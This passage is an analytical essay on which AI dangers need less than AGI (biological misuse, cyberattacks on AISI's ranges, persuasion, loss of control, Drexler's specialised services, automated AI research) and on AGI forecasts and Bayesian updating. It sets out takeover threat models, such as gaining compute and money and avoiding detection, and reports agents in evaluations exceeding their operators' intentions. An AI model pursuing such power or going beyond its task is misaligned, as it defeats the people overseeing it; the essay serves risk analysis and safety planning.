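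In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) finished. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from these 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%. The rate might be lower for everyone else, because people who chose correctly could also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the models had often given wrong advice on a step that requires no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

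Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence in any case, because the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the group without models managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for beginners.

However, the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry the product of one task into the next. A real attempt would require all of these, as well as secrecy. But the person misusing the model could do much of this, and the model would need only the abilities that person lacks. Because the user can set the goal, do the physical work and keep track of earlier results, most of the abilities that separate today's models from AGI make little difference here.

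Developers have taken precautions against this danger without waiting for AGI or for proof that their models pose it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

### Cyberattacks

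A cyberattack can do enormous damage without any AI. The NotPetya program, which Western governments attribute to Russia's military, spread through companies' networks in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. NotPetya could use only the methods its developers had built into it, whereas a general-purpose model can look for a way into a network that nobody has prepared it for.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted attack route.

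Zero Energy is a cybersecurity simulation of a company that does sensitive research. Each model started with a network connection but no login details, and its only instruction was to gain control of the research division's Windows systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. A model that fails about 22% of the time would still succeed in 12 runs out of 12 about one time in twenty, so these results don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra is perfectly reliable.

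AISI spent five months on its hardened cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models that solved the range formed hypotheses about its defences, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools.

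Two of the test's limitations are particularly important. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems that they should have had to work their way towards, so the test provides little evidence about their ability to break in from outside. The range also had automated protection but no security staff to watch for intruders or remove them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards too, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them.

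The UK's National Cyber Security Centre accepts these limits and says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This assessment seems balanced, because the test's lack of security staff is little reassurance to a company that also has none.

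The Zero Energy test required expert skill across much of computing, including operating systems, networks and cryptography, and the ability to keep working on a problem for many hours. It didn't require physical skill, social judgement or learning that lasts for months. Both successful models are general-purpose, so the test can't show whether a model trained only on computing would have done as well. Either way, a system doesn't have to be AGI to break into such a network.

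### Mass persuasion

Persuading a large population requires fluent conversation, knowledge of the subject and a low cost per person, but it may not require exceptional skill. Suppose a human campaigner talks to 20 people a day and changes one person's mind. A model that changed only one mind in 200 would be a tenth as persuasive, but if it held a million conversations a day, it would change 5,000 minds.

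In experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. With the right training, a small open model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then a leading model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

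These results suggest that developers can increase persuasive ability without increasing general intelligence. However, the participants had agreed to take part, while a real campaign would first have to get people's attention and would compete with other campaigns, which might also use models. These difficulties limit the harm, but a more general model would not obviously overcome them.

Winning an election or overthrowing a government by persuasion is much harder, because someone has to choose whom to persuade, respond to opponents and turn opinion into votes or orders. The danger doesn't depend on AGI if people do this work and use models for the conversations, but it becomes a form of losing control of AI if an AI system does all of it.

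### Lasting loss of human control

An AI system that took power would have to keep it while people tried to take it back. Besides meeting Carlsmith's three conditions, it would need to obtain computing power and money, avoid detection or resist people's response, and keep operating for months or years. It could not rely on a human accomplice to supply every ability it lacked, though it might hire or deceive people to do physical work.

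Whether such a system would need continual learning is unsettled, and Carlsmith doesn't assume that it would. It could keep notes, and its developers might even retrain it, unaware of what the system was doing. But its opponents would learn from each encounter, so it would be at a serious disadvantage if it kept repeating its early mistakes. Current models' weakness at correcting mistakes over long periods is therefore more reassuring here than for misuse.

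Another question is how far numbers and speed can make up for ability. Shah and colleagues point out that simply automating what people can already do, and running it at much greater scale and speed, could lead to results beyond anything people accomplish. A million copies of a competent hacker might be more dangerous than one brilliant hacker. A large group of systems could then meet Carlsmith's requirement that a system outperform the best humans, even if none of them was exceptional alone.

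AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in several evaluations across the industry, AI agents took actions their operators had not intended. A system evidently does not need to be AGI to go beyond its instructions. But exceeding a task's limits for a while is much easier than holding power against determined opposition, and such incidents are no evidence that current models could hold power in this way.

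Until recently, developers could argue that their models were safe because the models lacked the ability to cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues thought this "inability" argument suited the models of early 2025, but warned that it might soon stop applying. Developers would then have to show that they could detect and stop a harmful action, or that the model had no tendency to take one. They would need such an argument as soon as a model could cause severe harm, whether or not anyone called it AGI.

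People could also lose control without any system trying to take it. Shah and colleagues use the term structural risks for harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and that fixing a single system would not have prevented. For example, governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence over them. If machines did nearly all of this work, a government would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This danger requires automation across almost the whole economy, including physical work, so it plausibly would not arise before something like AGI.

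### Drexler's collection of specialised services

Even an economy run by machines might not need a single AGI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a large collection of specialised systems, which he calls "comprehensive AI services", could do everything people expect AGI to do. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers a limited result for some task, using limited resources in a limited time. An AGI agent would instead pursue open-ended goals indefinitely.

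Drexler's main example is translation. An excellent translator needs to know about history, chemistry, law and much else, but a translation service uses this knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then it stops. He concludes that a system can have very broad knowledge without having broad goals. This qualifies Carlsmith's argument, because a system can know what would happen if someone switched it off without using that knowledge in any plan.

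The collection would include services that coordinate others and services that develop new ones. If a user asked for something no existing service did, the collection would build a system to do it. Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. He thinks that people would therefore have little reason to build a self-modifying AGI agent, and that if somebody built one anyway, powerful services would already exist to help contain it.

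Dividing the abilities among services does very little to reduce the danger of misuse. A criminal who needs help with chemistry, programming and forged documents can use three services instead of one. Separate services might make access easier to control, because a provider could restrict the chemistry service to approved laboratories. But the criminal could look for another provider. Drexler lists the empowerment of "bad actors" among the risks of his model.

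The proposal does more to prevent loss of control. Developers can test a service thoroughly for one task, limit the information it receives, and use other services to check its work. No single component would have both the ability and the opportunity to plan a seizure of power.

But a system of connected services could still plan, even if no single service does. Suppose a company connects services for market research, programming, hiring and payments to a coordinating service, and tells it to maximise profit for as long as the company exists. Each service performs a limited task, but together they make and carry out plans towards an open-ended goal. Carlsmith explicitly allows for planners made of many parts, none of which plans by itself. Drexler also warns that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and says there is no clear boundary between services and agents.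 He considers it possible, or even likely, that people will build systems that pursue open-ended goals such as making money.

AI development since 2019 has followed Drexler's model only in part. Companies sell AI as a service, and most models work on a task until it is finished. But he doubted that anyone would find it worthwhile to train one undifferentiated system for very different tasks, and today a single general-purpose model provides many of the services he imagined as separate. The models that solved Zero Energy also had much more freedom than a translator, because they chose their own means of reaching a limited goal over many hours.

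Drexler's proposal spreads the danger from misuse across many systems. It reduces the danger of losing control only if people limit each system's goals and supervise how the systems work together. He shows that people could build advanced AI this way, but competition may push developers towards systems that need less supervision. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build planners with strategic awareness because they would be so useful.

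### Automated AI research

AI research is one service in Drexler's collection, and a system that is good at it could change how soon all the other dangers arrive. Such a system can help create abilities that it doesn't have itself. For example, it might discover a method for continual learning that developers could build into the next model. A danger that requires AGI could then depend on an earlier system that was not AGI.

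AI research requires programming, mathematics, and designing and interpreting experiments. A system could do this work without being able to understand contract law, comfort a patient or load a dishwasher. Many of the results are also easy to check, such as whether a new training method lowers the loss, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks with results that are easy to check.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, shows on a small scale how a model can help to train its successors. Gemini proposes changes to a program, another program measures the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced the total training time by about 1%. However, people chose the problem and decided how to measure success.

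Partial automation speeds research up less than one might expect, because people still have to do the rest. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it k times as fast, and the tasks have to be done one after another, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does 80% of the work 20 times as fast as people, research as a whole goes about 4.2 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would go only 5 times as fast. If it did 95% instantly, research could go 20 times as fast. A system can therefore have a large effect with only some of a researcher's abilities, but the abilities it lacks soon become the main limit. Large experiments also take time to run, however quickly AI designs them.

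Drexler argues that AI will eventually automate every part of AI research, because it will automate all human tasks and the tasks in AI research are human tasks. The argument is valid, but it assumes that AI will be able to do everything people can, so it can't show that a system well short of AGI could do all of AI research. Choosing a promising question, or recognising after a year that a project was a mistake, may require much of what we mean by general intelligence. Drexler's better point is that even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of human researchers' ideas.

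Faster research would not necessarily keep getting faster. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that automated research would produce more and better AI systems, which would automate more research, in a runaway loop. Whether this happens depends on how quickly new discoveries become harder to make. Suppose that the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and that each generation makes research s times as fast but the next advance d times as hard. Generation n then takes

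12 × (d/s)^(n−1) months

If s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, the first three generations take 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months, and any number of generations would fit into five years. The supply of chips and electricity would slow progress well before that. If the values are swapped, the generations take 12, 15 and 19 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the research. Nobody has measured either value well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

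Shah and colleagues also assume that AI progress is roughly continuous, meaning that abilities don't leap ahead without a similar increase in computing power and research effort. This would be less reassuring if research were automated, because ten small steps that would otherwise take ten years might take only one, leaving people less time to react to each.

### Dangers and the abilities they require

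In this table, "AGI" means human-level ability across cognitive tasks, which is the most common definition. "Disputed" means that people who accept the same facts about current models disagree about whether something less than AGI would be enough to pose the danger.

| Danger | Abilities required | Level and breadth | Does it wait for AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert uses AI to design a new biological agent | Predicting how biological sequences behave | Very high level in one narrow field | Does not wait |
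| A novice uses AI to make a known biological weapon | Explaining procedures, interpreting data and images, finding mistakes | Expert level at several skills in one field | Does not wait, though the size of the effect is uncertain |
| Break-ins to well-defended computer networks | Programming, security research, many hours of independent work | Expert level across much of computing | Does not wait |
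| Mass persuasion directed by people | Conversation, knowledge of the subject, low cost | Ordinary human level may be enough, in a narrow range of tasks | Does not wait |
| Faster AI research under human direction | Programming, running and checking experiments | Expert level at part of one profession | Does not wait |
| AI research without people | The same, plus choosing problems, judging ideas and learning from long projects | Expert level at the whole of one profession | Disputed |
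| AI systems take power and keep it | Carlsmith's three conditions, plus obtaining resources and overcoming opposition for a long time | Above the best humans in several fields, or lower with very many copies | Disputed |
| People lose influence because institutions no longer need them | Nearly all civilian and military work, including physical work | At least human level across almost the whole economy | Plausibly waits, though many specialised systems together could have the same effect |

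## How general-purpose models should change forecasts

Most published forecasts give a date for AGI or something close to it, and few give one for a particular danger. Anyone who thinks a danger can't arise before AGI will use the AGI date for that danger too. The published dates run from 2027 to the end of the century. Forecasters define the milestone differently and disagree about how fast AI is improving.

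### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks some of them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It asks others when machines will be able to take over every occupation. In 2023, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that they would be able to take over every occupation until 2116.

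These answers conflict, because occupations are made up of tasks. A machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The order of the questions, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, may explain the gap. Before people gave a date for all occupations, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring up obstacles that people don't think of when asked about "every task". Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts told people to "think feasibility, not adoption".

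The same conflict appeared in 2016, when researchers put the automation of every occupation 122 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It appeared again in the newest survey, which dates from December 2024 and which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The survey's 50% dates for automation were 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the difference is so large.

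The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. Even the newest answers are nearly two years old, and only about 10% of invited researchers replied. AI Impacts thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

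Small changes in the definition of AGI can also move its forecast date by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median answers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. Respondents thus expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%, and Bar-Hillel had a similar view of progress in translation. The hardest tasks therefore largely determine the forecast date if AGI must do every task, but hardly affect it if AGI need only do most tasks.

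Survey results also depend on who answers. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the other two. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) similarly criticizes a well-known earlier survey because 72 of its 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most cited researchers in AI.

### Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

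Anyone can enter a forecast on the platform Metaculus and change it when new evidence appears. Each question has written criteria for deciding when the event has happened.

The "weakly general" AI question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a single system to do four things. It must fool judges in a typed conversation test like the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition, and use common sense to interpret ambiguous sentences. It must also score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The harder "general" AI question requires a system to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, score highly on programming problems and on exam questions in dozens of subjects, and assemble a complicated model car from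 instructions.

In late October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. The uncertainty was large; the middle half of the combined forecast for the general system ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

Neither set of criteria matches the usual meaning of AGI. A system could meet both and still forget everything it learned at work last week. A highly capable model could also fail the criteria for a weakly general system, which allow no more than nine SAT exams in the training data, because a model trained on much of the Internet has probably read more. The forecast dates therefore depend partly on whether anyone will build and test a system that follows the rules.

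Forecasts also move in both directions. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was October 2027. By June 2026 it had slipped to June 2028, and four months later it was back in 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events. Its far more demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists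 before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Readers can easily miss the "if" in a conditional forecast. An expert who gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes before 2100, is giving only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The same calculation puts the experts' chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%.

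The panel's median expert also expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the progress that experts had expected over eight months appeared within three weeks.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts by extrapolating measurements instead of polling people. It became widely known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. The group forecasts several milestones separately. The earliest is an "automated coder", which exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

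One of their methods starts with uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If programmers work twice as fast with AI, uplift is 2. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until automated coder = T × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Here T is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift that would correspond to an automated coder. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, used median values of 5 months for T, 2 for U_now and 20 for U_AC. With those values, uplift reaches U_AC after 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

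The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff estimated their own at about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes that figure as a likely overestimate. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its method biased the result downwards. An uplift of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029.

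The group's forecasts have moved both ways within a year. In January 2026, its members expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported. By April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

In November the three forecasters revised their forecasts again, after METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Zvi quotes the new forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All three think that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi thinks the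 chance that the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 is somewhat under 50%.

The METR estimate deserves some caution. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* points out that the estimate also relies on data that outsiders can't see and on Anthropic's own measure of ability. Noahpinion contrasts the estimate with the argument that each further improvement in AI takes more research than the one before, in which case a doubled pace may not last.

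These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. Someone who gives a 50% chance of a milestone in 2027 on that assumption, and a 30% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it, should give the milestone a 35% chance overall.

| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Newest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
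| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100, median 2050 if so |
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | One system passes four fairly modest tests | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Median November 2030 |
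| Kokotajlo and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can take over AI research | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |

The forecasts differ partly because of their wording and partly because the forecasters expect different things to happen. The expert panel and Kokotajlo's group both describe AI that can do nearly all office work, but the panel's answers imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, while Kokotajlo's group gives at least 35% before 2028.

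We can't use past accuracy to decide which AGI forecasts to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate a year ahead. Nobody has a comparable record for AGI because, by most definitions, it has not arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all five had in recent years shortened their estimates of when AGI will arrive, but none seemed especially reliable.

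### A worked update

None of these forecasts shows how much of the change should come from the success of general-purpose models, but we can estimate it with Bayes' rule. The figures below are illustrative, and readers with different starting beliefs can substitute their own.

Suppose that in 2018, before GPT-3, a forecaster gives a 70% probability to the breakthrough view, which holds that a system can't become broad until researchers make a separate advance aimed at generality. The forecaster gives the remaining 30% to the broad-training view, which holds that training one model on enough varied data is sufficient.

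Developers then train a model that can translate, program and summarise contracts. The forecaster judges this four times as likely on the broad-training view, perhaps because it had an 80% chance of happening on that view and a 20% chance on the other. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × 4 = (30/70) × 4 = 120/70

The broad-training view now has a probability of 120/190, or 63%.

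Next, the forecaster needs the chance of human-level AI within ten years on each view, say 15% on the breakthrough view and 50% on the broad-training view. The overall chance is the average of these, weighted by how probable each view is:

- Before: 0.70 × 15% + 0.30 × 50% = 26%
- After: 0.37 × 15% + 0.63 × 50% = 37%

A rise of 11 or 12 percentage points can move a median date a long way. If the chance were the same every year, a 26% chance within ten years would put the median about 24 years away, and a 37% chance would put it about 15 years away.

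The breakthrough view gets 20% rather than zero because its supporters have two reasonable replies to the existence of a broad model. One is Goertzel's, that the model handles many tasks but isn't general in the sense he meant. The other is that there was a breakthrough, in the design of neural networks, but people didn't recognise it as research on general intelligence. These replies also make the view harder to test, because it now fits nearly anything a broad model might do.

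The result changes with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Broad-training view after the update | Human level within ten years, before | Human level within ten years, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 26% | 37% |
| A broad model is only twice as likely on the broad-training view | 46% | 26% | 31% |
| A broad model is ten times as likely on that view | 81% | 26% | 43% |
| The broad-training view starts at 10% | 31% | 19% | 26% |
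| The broad-training view starts at 50% | 80% | 33% | 43% |
| The ten-year chances are 30% and 40%, not 15% and 50% | 63% | 33% | 36% |

The last row matters most. A forecaster can completely change their view of where breadth comes from and barely change their forecast date, if they think human-level AI is about equally far off under both views.

It is also easy to count the evidence twice. GPT, Claude and Gemini are all broad, but their developers used much the same method, so their successes are not three independent pieces of evidence. Multiplying the odds by four a second time would raise the probability of the broad-training view to 87% without justification. Applying the update to a forecast from 2026 would also count the evidence twice, because its forecasters already knew about these models.

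### What breadth leaves unsettled

The example assumes that whatever makes a model broad also brings it closer to human-level ability. People who hold a third view, the plateau view, disagree. They think broad training easily produces a model that can attempt nearly anything, but that the model then stays below human level at important things until researchers find new methods. Hassabis's list of missing breakthroughs would fit this view. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it possible that progress with current methods will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

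Suppose the forecaster splits the original 30% equally between the plateau view and the broad-training view, which now includes the claim that broad training leads to human-level AI. A broad model is equally likely under both views. After such a model appears, the probability of the breakthrough view falls to 37% and the other two rise to about 32% each. If the chance of human-level AI within ten years is 15% under the plateau view, as it is under the breakthrough view, the overall chance rises only from 20% to 26%, half the earlier increase.

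The plateau view and the broad-training view both predict more breadth, so only evidence about how well models perform compared with people can distinguish them. If a steady rise in scores compared with people is twice as likely on the broad-training view as on either of the others, observing one raises the probability of that view from 32% to 48% and the overall chance from 26% to 32%. A long period with no progress on an important ability could cancel this out. The domain scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 show both patterns, since the total more than doubled while memory storage stayed at zero.

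In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll is small, and its question was about AGI rather than breadth, so the 52.4% could include supporters of both the breakthrough view and the plateau view.

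The same researchers don't treat the need for a breakthrough as a reason to expect a long wait. Of them, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is here or will arrive within five years. A forecaster who thinks a new method is necessary still has to estimate how long it will take to find, and thousands of well-funded people are looking for one.

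### Obstacles already passed

Many older forecasts included time for achieving breadth. Once that has happened, the forecaster should take that time out and estimate only what remains.

The size of the correction depends on how likely the forecaster thought breadth was. Suppose that in 2018 a forecaster gave breadth a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and AGI a 12% chance. AGI requires breadth, so the 12% falls entirely within the 50%. Once breadth arrives, the chance of AGI by 2030 becomes 12/50, or 24%. If the forecaster had given breadth only a 25% chance and AGI the same 12%, the chance of AGI would become 48%. Forecasters who most doubted breadth therefore have the most to correct, though raising their estimate again for the same success would count it twice.

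The correction applies only if today's models have overcome the obstacle that the forecaster had in mind. A forecaster who meant the difficulty of building a system that can learn any new job as it comes up would say that today's models have not overcome it.

Meeting one requirement can also leave the forecast date unchanged if another takes longer to meet. For example, when GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, the Metaculus question on weakly general AI still required a system to meet its other criteria, so the date depended on the slowest of them. Forecasts of AGI now depend mainly on abilities such as continual learning and reliability over long tasks, so they should be based on measurements of those abilities rather than the number of subjects in which a model can pass an exam.

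Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, thinks the term AGI has become less useful. He says in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* that it made sense from a distance, when AI systems were narrow and played chess or Go, but means less now that systems are already fairly general.

### Dangers that arrive together

If every dangerous ability needed its own narrow system, progress on one would be little evidence of progress on the others. If three such abilities each became possible at a random time in the next 20 years, an average of ten years would pass between the first and the last. Society could learn from the first and prepare for the others.

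If all three instead depend on the same general-purpose model, and each becomes possible at a random time within the same three years, the average gap between the first and the last is only 18 months. Because models' abilities tend to rise together, this second case is closer to the present, though a developer can still widen the gaps by training a model intensively in one area.

Shared causes also change how to combine separate estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk one at a time. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it caused either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the second threshold is much lower.

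If those 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they all depended on the same advance in AI, so that either all of them happened or none did, the chance would be 10%, but it would be a chance of 18 catastrophes together. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't work it out from the separate ratings.

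A warning in one area should therefore raise concern about the others. When a model is better than expected at breaking into networks, its developer has a reason to repeat the biology tests early. But if general-purpose models stop improving, several dangers will recede at the same time.

### Dating a danger by the abilities it requires

A forecaster can date a danger that needs only some human abilities in four steps:

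1. List the abilities that the harm requires and the level of each. Leave out anything that a human accomplice or an existing tool can supply.
2. For each remaining ability, find the closest measurement and estimate when models will reach the required level.
3. Estimate when one system, or several working together, will have all of these abilities at once. This can't be earlier than the date for the slowest.
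4. Allow for the time it takes someone to get access to the system and use it, and for any safeguards that stand in the way.

In the third step, the estimate depends largely on the least likely ability. If models have a 90% chance of acquiring one ability by 2028 and a 40% chance of acquiring another by then, the chance that they acquire both is between 30% and 40%, however the two abilities are related.

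The choice of measurement in the second step can move a date by more than a year. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, estimates that models' 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Redwood had expected it to be only about four times longer. It thinks the horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 corresponds to about 17 months of progress. An attacker who can immediately see whether a break-in has worked may therefore get effective help from AI well before a manager whose projects take a year to judge.

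An AGI date can be a poor guide to when AI will be capable of expert cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in 2026. Someone who believed that expert break-ins had to wait for AGI, and used the expert panel's median date, would have expected them in about 2050. Reliable attacks on companies with human defenders may come later than 2026, but there is no reason to think they are 24 years away. AISI was forecasting exactly the right ability and still expected its network to last longer, so choosing the right measurement doesn't guarantee an accurate date.

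Of the published forecasts, the answers to AI Impacts' question about occupations are the most relevant to the slow loss of human influence, which depends on machines doing nearly all work. But the 2098 date is probably too late, because governments could stop depending on most citizens well before machines could do every occupation. If the question's wording pushed that date back by decades, the loss of influence could come much sooner.

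The date of an AI takeover is harder to forecast because people disagree about which abilities it needs. One commenter on AI Impacts' *‘high level machine intelligence’ (HLMI) and ‘full automation of labor’ (FAOL)* argued that AI could kill everyone before either of the survey's milestones arrives, so the survey's dates are little help in predicting when that might happen. The argument is sound if an AI can take over with only some human abilities, as Carlsmith's conditions allow. In that case, a date for AI that can automate AI research is a more useful warning than a date for AI that can do every job, because a system that automates AI research could help create any missing abilities. Someone who thinks a takeover needs the full range of human abilities should use the later date.

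An AGI forecast is still useful because it gives a latest date for dangers that require only human-level cognitive abilities. A system that matched people across all cognitive tasks would, by definition, have all of those abilities. Dangers that require better-than-human ability or robots could come after AGI.

### Whether this repeats the first-step fallacy

Dreyfus might have objected that AI can become more capable without getting any closer to general intelligence. A critic could argue that, although language models have done more than chess programs did, raising the probability of AGI because of them repeats the mistake people made about Deep Blue.

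A hand-built chess machine and a general-purpose model affect the forecast differently. People who thought breadth needed a separate breakthrough had as much reason as anyone else to expect the chess machine to succeed, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the 30% for broad training stays at 30%. But their view made it unlikely that a model would do hundreds of tasks nobody had separately programmed. Such a model therefore raises the odds for broad training, even without assuming that broad training will lead all the way to AGI.

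The objection does count against forecasts that extend a trend until it reaches AGI. When the AI Futures Project assumes that uplift will keep doubling until it reaches 20, it assumes that programming has no hard final part where the trend would stop holding. Its members know this, and Eli Lifland, one of the three forecasters, moves his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown limitations. He says that he was right to do so with the group's previous model. In the worked example, including the plateau view makes the same allowance. A forecaster who leaves that view out, or gives it 1%, commits the first-step fallacy.

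A forecasting method that could only move dates earlier would also deserve the criticism. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Redwood Research lowered its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, partly because progress that year had not been unusually fast. This steady progress was also a reason to trust the existing trend more, which would favour automation by 2033, but Redwood didn't think this outweighed the evidence for a later date.

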